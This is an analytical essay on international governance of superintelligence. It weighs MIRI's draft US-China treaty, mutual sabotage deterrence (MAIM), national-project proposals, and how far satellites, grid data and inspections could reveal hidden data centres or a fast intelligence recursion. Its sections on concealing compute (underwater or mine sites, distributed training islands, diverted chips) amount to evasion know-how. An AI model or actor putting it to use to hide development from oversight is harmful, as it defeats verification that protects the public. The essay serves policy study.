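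MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a fifteen-article agreement under which the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². The limit is severe, since GPT-4's training took about 20 times that maximum in 2023. People could keep using existing models, and inspectors could permit specialised training, such as for medicine.

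Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. This cut-off makes sense because, at typical utilization, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and five years to reach the banned level.

Better training methods would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the monitoring threshold, and those same 16 chips could train it in about a week. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient general-purpose AI, better AI chips and training spread across many sites.

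Restricting research would be the most intrusive part of the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers involved, but argue that a race would concentrate far more power in the hands of a few people. They also acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, and might have to last for decades.

The draft works best if governments stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, such as Scher and colleagues' example of an AI that can automate much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people use existing chips and models as well as what they train. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so there may not be much time left.

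### Checking compliance

The treaty would start with inspectors at monitored facilities, since location checks and other chip-based methods are not yet reliable enough on their own. The inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips to prevent large training runs. To find hidden chips, governments would use sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and spies, and could demand short-notice inspections.

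Research is harder to monitor because it may leave no physical trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and watch for unexplained changes in their work. These measures could plausibly detect large secret teams, but they are less likely to detect a few people with a good idea.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One design would put special-purpose devices in data centres and analyse sensitive information, without revealing it, in a separate data centre that both sides had checked.

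*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks to show what could still go wrong. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Inspections could reassure one government but also help it spy on the other. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

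Daley thinks AI could make this problem worse. As AI improves, inspectors can learn more from the same records, including things the host never meant to reveal. The host then has reason to share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating.

An easier agreement might only require each country to declare large training runs and let the other monitor them. It would give both sides warning without limiting what they built. But Daley points out that a leader who expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to give a rival that warning. Even this agreement therefore requires leaders to doubt that moving first would give them such an advantage.

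### Whether a treaty without force is empty

Hendrycks and his co-authors consider promises too weak to stop a race. Hendrycks writes in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that voluntary industry pauses cannot change governments' pursuit of military dominance through AI. The same objection applies to a treaty if nobody would punish a government for breaking it.

MIRI's draft agreement allows force. A country accused of cheating would have five days to answer. Other members could then impose sanctions, restrict its assets or go to the UN Security Council. If those measures failed, or in an emergency, they could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. They would have to explain publicly why they acted, limit the harm to others and stop once the banned work stopped.

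The treaty ultimately relies on much the same threat as MAIM, but has clearer rules for when to act on it. Agreed thresholds and inspections would give a government better grounds for action than suspicion alone, and should make mistaken attacks less likely.

The treaty would be weakest against the two countries that matter most. The United States and China would make up its Executive Council, which would decide by unanimous consent. If that rule applied to disputes, either could block a finding against itself, and the other would have to back down or attack a nuclear power. A member could also leave with 12 months' notice. It would have to help ensure that it could not then build superintelligence, but a government leaving to build it would have little reason to cooperate. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years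 later.

The force a treaty needs also depends on what its members want. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. If both governments accepted this argument, they would be in a trust dilemma, and the treaty might need little force.

MIRI accepts that governments won't adopt its full draft now, and proposes smaller steps first. The two countries could promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, set up direct communication between senior officials, and notify each other of major training runs. They would then test verification methods together before negotiating binding limits. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight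 (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

### A slower race in the open

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a deal, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence without stopping AI development for the whole period. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, countries would declare their computing infrastructure, pause new training while they negotiate, and resume it once frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Dozens of companies would then catch up with the leaders.

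Plan A assumes that the first mover's advantage could be enormous. The AI Futures Project expects an uncontrolled race to end in human extinction or in a tiny group controlling the world's only superintelligences for some months. Sharing the research is meant to prevent anyone from getting that far ahead.

This gives Plan A an advantage over MIRI's halt in dealing with cheats. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1% could be a serious problem for a halt. Berg and Ho projected the equivalent of 27 million H100s for American customers alone, and 1% of that is 270,000. If someone could link a tenth of those, they could pass MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in about a day. Exceeding the limit is a long way from building superintelligence, but a secret project could keep improving while everyone else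 stood still. Under Plan A, it would have to outpace open projects that had far more chips.

Openness would also make dangerous research available to everyone, including governments that later left the deal. Plan A's safeguard against this is "mutually assured compute destruction", which keeps each side's data centres where the other could destroy them. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises the idea of putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia as if those countries had no say. It also argues that vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to seize them, or to destroy them after a false alarm. Unlike submarines, these data centres would not survive a first strike, so each government might feel pressure to act first.

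## How advocates of a US-led project respond

Advocates of a national project have written little that names MAIM. Aschenbrenner expected rivals to attempt sabotage, but he published his essays nine months before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their paper on MAIM. Harris and Harris published a month after that paper and addressed the idea only in a footnote, where they credited Hendrycks and called the resulting standoff "potentially unstable".

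Most replies that name MAIM come from researchers who aren't campaigning for a US-led project. Delaney lists critics at RAND, MIRI and his own institute, none of whom speak for their employers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), for example, looks for changes that would let the threat of sabotage work as a deterrent. MIRI wants a halt, so its criticism doesn't help those who want to race. The advocates' side therefore comes mostly from their general writing on security, China and diplomacy.

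### Vulnerability as a reason for better security

Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that a bid for dominance would fail because American data centres are vulnerable. Harris and Harris, who documented much of that vulnerability, think the government should start fixing it. They want attacks to be difficult enough that the United States could tell who was responsible and credibly threaten to retaliate, though they do not expect to make any site impregnable.

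If the project were secure against covert attacks, China would lose its less escalatory options. It would have to choose between leaving the project alone and attacking it so conspicuously that Washington could hardly ignore it.

Some of the protection for data centres is cheap. A $20,000 attack could close a $2 billion data centre, and fixing the flaw would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, or roughly 0.02% of the site's value. Harris and Harris want former special forces operators to look for such flaws while a data centre is still being designed. Engineers could test defences on a single AI chip, or on eight with a simulated network, before building them at full scale.

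Researchers would also move out of city offices, where spies can easily hide listening equipment. They would accept continuous monitoring and hand over their phones and laptops for review. Because such rules slow research, Harris and Harris want companies to develop tools that make highly secure work less cumbersome, possibly with government subsidies. They also want officials to brief the laboratories regularly on foreign threats.

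The supply chain would be much harder to fix. The United States would have to make as many of its own transformers, power supplies, cables and cooling parts as possible, along with a simple replacement for the Taiwanese chips that monitor servers. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence was to control everything from the mining of minerals to final installation.

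Some advocates of a US-led project would attack Chinese AI projects from the start, partly because operators they interviewed said that nobody knows whether a capability works until they have used it against a real adversary. By contrast, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted better cyberattack capabilities mainly as a threat in their essay for TIME.

Advocates also argue that a project can't protect its secrets without protecting its buildings. If saboteurs destroyed a secure data centre, the project would have to stop work or move to a less secure site, where spies could steal the model weights. But according to another footnote, which again credits Hendrycks, this argument applies only in a race. If both countries were only trying to stop each other from building superintelligence, an attack would delay the project, but the weights could stay safe in secure storage. The decision to race therefore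 creates part of the need to harden the buildings.

There is little reason to oppose the cheap repairs, since they would protect ordinary AI services too. The full programme has a timing problem because, as Harris and Harris themselves say, moving the supply chains would take years. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a state hardened its project and ignored demands for transparency, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of hostile intent. Those rivals could then attack before the work was finished.

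Better security, such as guards and stronger buildings, would not make every kind of sabotage traceable either. Harris and Harris warn that China could quietly divert generators and transformers to its own data centres, and that Americans would blame the delays on ordinary shortages.

### Refusing mutual vulnerability

A government could reject the standoff altogether. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its AI development, make its progress difficult for rivals to judge, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this strategy risky and do not endorse it, but they think it is not obviously riskier than relying on MAIM without strong coordination on red lines and escalation.

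Advocates' main reason for taking a US-led project seriously is that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which states deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, would preserve the current balance of power if it succeeded. The United States might then lose an opportunity to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. American politicians might also refuse to negotiate under a threat of sabotage because voters would see negotiating as giving in to blackmail.

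Aschenbrenner, who does advocate a project, seems to favour something similar. According to Dubach, he wants nuclear deterrence to cover strikes on American data centres. Such a threat has some precedent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Hardening and threats of retaliation can reinforce each other. Suppose China's leaders value preventing American dominance at 100 and think an attack has an 80% chance of doing so. The attack is then worth 80 to them, and retaliation whose harm they put at 60 won't deter them. If hardening cuts the chance of success to 40%, the attack is worth only 40, and the same threat deters them. But if they think Washington would carry out the threat only half the time, the expected harm falls to 30, and attacking looks worthwhile again.

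In the example, the strategy would be most dangerous while the United States was still building its defences, because an attack would then have close to an 80% chance of success and China would do better to strike early than to wait. The more decisive superintelligence looks, the more China would risk to prevent American dominance. Advocates who expect a permanent advantage would therefore need a terrifying threat that Beijing believed in order to deter an attack.

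A threat of retaliation also depends on identifying the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, which would undermine the Harrises' hope of tracing attacks. MAIM can work without attribution, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, so false trails would do more harm to a defender relying on retaliation than to the attacker.

Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States could not hide the energy use of a superintelligence project. Intelligence specialists also told them that spreading the work across several states would leave the links between sites too exposed. Washington might be able to hide its researchers' progress, but it would then struggle to reassure China. Delaney recommends such reassurance to anyone who prefers an American race to MAIM.

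He advises people who prefer MAIM to stop short of the highest standard of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it with cyberattacks instead of missiles. This is almost the reverse of the Harrises' plan. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argued that even stealing model weights could count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On that view, a project that prevented theft would remove one of a rival's least violent ways to protect itself.

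### The claim that the race exists anyway

Harris and Harris's most direct answer to the sabotage argument is that giving up a national project would not remove the danger. They consider sabotage "just as likely" if private companies continue to develop frontier AI on their own. They describe how it might happen:

1. An American company gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. China sees this and steals what it needs to reproduce the work.
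3. China sabotages the company's remaining work, probably in a way that it can deny.
4. Chinese companies finish the project.

Some of the security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including former officers of the National Security Agency, thought this was the most likely result of the current course. If they are right, the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories, and faster American research may help China as much as the United States. Harris and Harris therefore want security to come before further progress.

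Aschenbrenner makes a broader claim, that some kind of government project is inevitable. He expects officials to step in once they understand what the companies are building, so he sees the main choice as whether they do so early or in the middle of an intelligence recursion. Starting early would give them a couple of years to improve security and prepare the people in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is more neutral. It treats government control as a scenario and identifies four priorities and seven safety features to reduce its risks, which would be useful even to someone who hopes the government never takes control.

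So far, there is little evidence that a US-led project is inevitable. By late May 2026, Dubach had found no evidence that the laboratories had merged, that democracies had formed a coalition or that Congress had provided trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so his prediction could still come true, but Washington has mostly encouraged private competition instead.

Harris and Harris's best-known figure for Chinese ambition, a one trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure, also looks weaker on inspection. They value it at about $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, and suggest that it could be the first move in a national superintelligence strategy. The money was financing that the state-owned Bank of China planned to provide to the AI industry over five years. That is about $55 billion a year on their conversion, compared with the $300 billion they expected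 the big American cloud companies to spend in 2025 alone.

Companies are racing, and their work would attract spies and saboteurs, but this supports government protection more than government leadership. Harris and Harris want excellent security at the existing laboratories even if the US government never starts a project. Advocates who warn of spies and saboteurs also concede much of the case for MAIM, since they predict that a rival would steal from and sabotage whoever came close to superintelligence.

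A national project might still increase the danger. Beijing can see several competing companies as a commercial industry, even if it worries about where their work will lead. That would be harder if Congress had pooled the country's chips and announced that the aim was to build superintelligence first.

### Offering a deal from strength

Aschenbrenner's answer to sabotage is to offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on Chinese AI. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes making the offer once it is clear that the United States will win, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects.

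He models the plan on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that followed. Countries received help with nuclear power and agreed not to build bombs, and American military power backed the arrangement. In the AI version, the United States would also promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that joined.

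Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement made before the race to superintelligence is won would be too easy to break. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. With superintelligence, he argues, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and a secret crash programme could undo a treaty almost at once.

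That same argument makes his deal hard to time. In his final footnote he accepts that countries will have "a big incentive" to disable enemy data centres before the leader has pulled away for good. China would be most tempted to attack around the time it realised it was losing, which is also when Aschenbrenner would offer the deal. If Washington offered it earlier, Beijing could still hope to win, and if Washington waited longer, China might already have attacked.

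The nuclear comparison also supports Aschenbrenner's deal less than it seems to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty barred members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but allowed five countries that had them, including the Soviet Union and China, to keep them. The United States never persuaded either to disarm in return for civilian reactors. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would be asked to give up the most powerful weapon of its time while the United States, its main rival, kept it.

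Even a generous offer would depend on a promise that nobody could enforce. Delaney points out that once the United States could overpower every rival, ordinary international pressure would no longer make it keep its promise. He suggests that Washington could build the promise into its AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to create an AI without the same restriction. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

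Self-interest might make the promise somewhat more believable. Delaney notes that even a dominant United States could decide that crushing China was not worth it. A conflict would take resources away from economic growth and end profitable trade, and any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons would still threaten American cities. But China's safety would then depend on Washington's calculations, and China has a nuclear deterrent to avoid that dependence.

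*Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, goes further and proposes giving rivals some power over the most capable systems as well as a share of the benefits. Sharing control would let China check that the United States was keeping its word, and would give China something to lose by attacking. But the United States would give up the sole control that makes a national project attractive to its supporters.

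### Chip controls alongside a project

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the Harrises treat nonproliferation as a substitute for a US-led project. Aschenbrenner thinks that only American leadership could create and enforce nonproliferation rules. He expects the project to use superintelligence to defend critical infrastructure against hackers and to stop states such as North Korea from developing new weapons. On this view, chip controls can delay other countries, but someone still has to prepare for the end of that delay.

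Harris and Harris want much stricter export controls than the United States has now. Current policy mostly lists companies that may not receive sensitive technology, and a banned company can get around the list by setting up a new subsidiary. In China and some other markets, Harris and Harris would let chipmakers, designers and equipment firms sell only to approved buyers.

Advocates of a US-led project use the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule to illustrate how small orders can get around a limit on chips. The rule capped some countries at 50,000 advanced chips but did not count orders of fewer than 1,700. Thirty orders just under that size would have doubled a country's allowance. Washington has since abandoned the rule, but any system that exempts small orders has the same weakness.

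Advocates also think a US-led project could lead to arms control. No national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously, and they cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles as a reason for distrust. But they want the project to support work on tamper-proof chips that could monitor compliance, so that a future agreement would not have to depend on trust.

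These are reasonable arguments for doing several things at once, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want their policies to work together. But the arguments don't show that nonproliferation needs a national project. The Commerce Department cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release without owning Anthropic or training a model of its own. Governments can also fund verification research without such a project.

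The combination could even make nonproliferation harder, because China would have little reason to help enforce controls that the United States presented as part of a programme to win the race and sabotage Chinese laboratories.

### An Apollo programme instead

Some people want a large public effort but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat who works at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, argue that any such programme should resemble Apollo, which was public and led by civilians.

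These advocates expect AGI to be useful across the whole economy, as electricity is, rather than to be a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage just by existing. In their view, the country that applies AGI most widely would gain the most, and secrecy would make wide use harder. They point to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with the bomb.

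Their programme would have seven aims:

- spread AI through the economy, with education and local advisers like those who help farmers adopt new methods
- build civilian applications in areas such as health care and education
- fund approaches to AGI that companies neglect
- pay for research on safety and security
- collect better data, including records of how experts solve real problems
- expand energy production, especially nuclear power
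- use diplomacy to avoid a militarised race with China.

Chessen and Martell estimate that a programme on the scale of Apollo would cost about $100 billion a year today. They also doubt that the United States would win a race to build the most infrastructure. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and they say China adds five times as much generating capacity each year as the United States. An American lead in chips might not make up for this.

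If the programme were open, Chinese officials could read its budget and published research instead of guessing at its purpose. If American methods spread quickly, China could use many of them too, and the gap between the countries would be less likely to become decisive. There would also be no single obvious target. An attack on computers that served schools and hospitals would harm many civilians, so it would be harder to justify and more likely to bring retaliation.

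That last protection conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side being able to disable the other's dangerous projects without hurting many people. If one company in the programme began an intelligence recursion on the same computers, China would have to choose between a very destructive attack and no attack.

Openness would not make the programme's purpose clear, either. Chessen and Martell want the United States to lead the world in AGI, and they call the most expensive models critical national assets that need protection from theft. A Chinese analyst could reasonably ask what the closed part of an open programme was doing. Chessen and Martell acknowledge that Apollo itself advanced rocket and guidance technology with military uses. Apollo was also part of a race, in which the Soviet Union ran a secret programme to land on the Moon first.

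The Soviet Union could accept losing the race to the Moon because an American landing did not threaten its survival. China could tolerate an Apollo programme for AGI in the same way only if Chessen and Martell are right that AGI will not be a wonder weapon. Anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence would find a civilian programme as threatening as a military one, because the government could take control of it later.

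## Whether a rival would see the project in time

The sabotage argument assumes that a rival would notice a bid for superintelligence in time to stop it. The rival would have to find the large data centres, learn what their operators are running on them, and judge how close that work is to superintelligence. There is strong evidence that outsiders can find large data centres, much less that they can tell what runs inside, and very little that they can judge how close the work is to superintelligence, which is what a government deciding whether to attack would most need to know.

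### Finding the data centres

Anyone who can buy satellite images can find the biggest sites. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* covered 96 AI data centres that could draw 19.6 gigawatts in total, including 15.1 for their computers. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The largest site by power is Amazon's New Carlisle in Indiana, at 1.037 gigawatts. The largest by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of just over a million H100s and covers about 3.5 square kilometres, according to Epoch AI's *Data center sizes*.

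Cooling equipment makes these data centres recognisable in satellite images, because there is a lot of it and it has to sit outdoors. It can also show when a site starts operating. In a satellite image of Meta's data centre in Eagle Mountain, Utah, Epoch's analysts saw blurred, spinning fans and cars parked by the entrances, and concluded that two buildings were running.

Smaller sites are harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out what an outsider could see at different sizes:

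| Computing power, in H100s | Approximate power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

The estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW rests on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller ones.

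It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% to particular sites, partly because it focused on the largest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may have no known owner. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Washington can't tell from these figures whether China has illegally acquired computing power equal to a quarter of the Colossus 2 data center or to nearly one and a half of them.

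A rival would almost certainly see a national project on one enormous site, like the one Harris and Harris proposed, but would have much more trouble proving that the country had no other site.

### How large a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one near the upper end would be hard to hide. A facility of 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might be able to power a hidden site without using the public grid.

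A state could also put the site under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. A rival would have the best chance of detecting the site during construction and maintenance. A data center in a disused mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

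The AI Futures Project has a much larger estimate for its Plan A scenario, in which China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States. According to the estimate quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has today, though the scenario's world has far more chips by then. The comments don't make clear how far that number takes detection into account. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

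There is even less evidence on how long such a project would stay hidden. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a period of two years, but as a deadline for inspectors rather than a prediction. It comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in algorithms + growth in spending)

A developer who starts a training run longer than T will lose to one who waits and begins later with better chips and methods. Under a treaty that slowed progress, Parshall assumes annual growth rates of 6%, 50% and 3%. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to about 0.49 a year, so T, the reciprocal, is about 740 days. Catching a secret run within that time would deny the cheat most of the run's value.

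In those two years, a hidden site with 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4's. The site would draw 32 MW, as much as 26,000 homes. But Colossus 2 has more than 55 times as much computing power and could do the same work in about two weeks. A hidden site of this size would therefore be a poor way to win an open race, unless its researchers had much better methods than anyone else.

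### Spreading the work over many sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every small batch of data, so engineers put them close together. DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method, divides the chips into "islands", each of which trains its own copy of the model for a while before combining its results with the others'. Import AI (2025) reported that a newer version cut the required network capacity by a factor of about 100 in tests on models with billions of parameters. It also observed that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by watching large data centres, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

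Nobody has published how much efficiency a training run loses when it is split this way at the scale of a frontier model. Parshall's simulations suggest the loss is small unless there are many islands with little memory and slow connections.

The smallest island Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. It draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power when closed, and only six of the 796 larger buildings in one sample had demand that steady. A 20,000-chip project would need 1,250 such islands, each with a landlord, an electricity bill and someone to repair it.

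Utilities have found hidden loads like this before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, and Parshall estimates that there were 4,000 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Islands behind the meter of a large factory would be harder to find, and inspectors would have to visit some sites in person.

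This is encouraging for a treaty under which governments share their grid data. It helps much less against a national project, because the government hiding the computers would also control access to the meters. To get the data, a foreign intelligence service would have to hack the utilities or recruit one of their employees.

A country could also disguise a project by spreading it across several sites. If the United States split one training run among ten known commercial data centres, China could have good pictures of all ten and still not know that they were training the same model.

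### What the computers are doing

Satellite images show very little about what a data centre is for. Epoch's researchers say that even with a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it", as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. AI companies rent computers from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and some of the contracts are secret.

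Training makes electricity use rise and fall in a regular rhythm that close measurement can reveal, and Parshall cites research that used this pattern to distinguish training from running a finished model. The distinction is least useful in an intelligence recursion, the case that matters most, because thousands of copies of a finished model would be doing the research. Much of that work might look from outside like a busy commercial service.

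A rival would therefore need human sources or access to the laboratory's own computers, and China may have both. Perrigo reported that Harris and Harris had learned of a theft of intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, though the account did not identify the attackers. Even the American government has had trouble finding out what the companies are doing. The Washington Times (2025) described policymakers as slowly acknowledging how little they knew about work inside private laboratories.

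If Washington merged the laboratories, China would have fewer organisations to watch, which could make a national project easier to find than today's companies. But the secrecy rules that advocates want would cut off many of China's sources, so the project could be harder to understand.

### Arnold's objection

In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case against relying on observation. He argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter just as much. A rival could count every chip correctly and still miss a discovery that made those chips far more productive.

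His example is DeepSeek's R1, which senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said had surprised them. Their surprise is evidence that governments can misjudge a rival's progress. It is weaker evidence that such progress is impossible to observe, since DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 two months earlier and published much of its method. American officials seem to have missed information that was largely public.

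Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and thinks the number of laboratories will strain those agencies' resources. For now, China can track its rival's progress more easily than the United States can, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese firms work closely with a secretive state. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which American analysts can study.

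A laboratory that finds an intruder cannot easily tell whether a rival is monitoring its progress or stealing its research. A government might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. If the rival discovered the deception, it would have reason to distrust any later reassurance.

Missed signals and false alarms are both dangerous. American agencies might overlook a powerful new model design in China and learn of it only when China had superintelligence. Or they might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival has begun a recursion. Suppose also that analysts recognise 90% of real cases but raise the alarm in 5% of ordinary years. When they do raise it, the chance that it is real is:

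(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

Nearly three in four alarms would be false, even though the analysts are quite good. They could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but would then miss more real cases or recognise them later.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is a danger of racing to superintelligence rather than a flaw in MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to win states the right to inspect each other. David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, finds this circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack over a red line it could not monitor until the threat had won it inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the danger comes from the race, but that does not make the project easier to observe.

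### Better algorithms

As methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power, so more of the work can move to sites that are easy to hide. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues used, a task that needs a million H100s today will need about 37,000 in three years. That is within the range Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal. They expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of any verification scheme to fail, well before the monitoring of known chips.

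A published improvement has a smaller effect on a race, because it also helps the rival's larger data centres. But a country that kept the improvement secret could pull ahead without building anything new. A rival would find this the hardest kind of progress to detect, since the discovery might exist only in a few people's notes and a few thousand lines of code.

Abecassis adds that a model can become considerably more capable after its main training ends, when engineers give it further training or better tools. Developers often cannot predict these gains, so a foreign spy who obtained an accurate test report could still underestimate what the model could do months later.

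### How much warning there would be

Hendrycks has suggested that an intelligence recursion "would likely take months" and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. He and Khoja say Abecassis argues that it might take only days or weeks, but Abecassis's essay gives no figure. Abecassis writes that others find it plausible that a recursion could go too fast for a rival to identify and respond to, and that a red line drawn so late leaves little room for error.

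Hendrycks and Khoja answer that "most projections" give months to years, but do not name the projections in their text. The shortest time in the debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Arnold quotes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. The definition was part of a theoretical discussion written years before modern language models, and it was not based on measurement.

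Delaney also expects a takeoff to last months to years, because AI has improved fairly steadily so far. He points out that a very slow takeoff might give nobody a decisive advantage, while a very fast one might take China by surprise, so MAIM works best between these extremes. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might collect the right information and misread it.

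The disagreement is easier to see in a simple model of research, like the one in *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*:

rate of software progress = research effort / difficulty

Research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Suppose automation multiplies research effort by ten while difficulty doubles. Progress is then five times as fast, and a year's work takes about ten weeks. If effort rises a hundredfold instead, a year's work takes about a week. People who expect a quick recursion think millions of AI researchers would raise effort enormously. People who expect a slower one think the supply of chips for experiments would limit progress, however many researchers there were. The model favours the slower view because it assumes that progress depends almost entirely on computing power for experiments.

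Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would make a recursion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. At that rate, a recursion that took three months with all of a country's chips would take about 18 months with a tenth of them. A project small enough to hide would therefore take much longer, giving spies more time to find it. Larsen says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

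Even a recursion of several months would give a rival less time to act than its length suggests. If it lasted six months, and the rival took two to notice it and one to confirm the evidence and reach a decision, three would remain. At that pace, a three-week recursion would end before the rival noticed it.

Abecassis therefore wants earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. Rivals could see a breach of these long before a recursion began. But according to Epoch, five companies' sites already have more than 600,000 H100-equivalents each, and their owners use them for commercial AI. A red line based on size would give early warning but also many false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines, and think inspections could make them workable.

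### The Manhattan Project as a test

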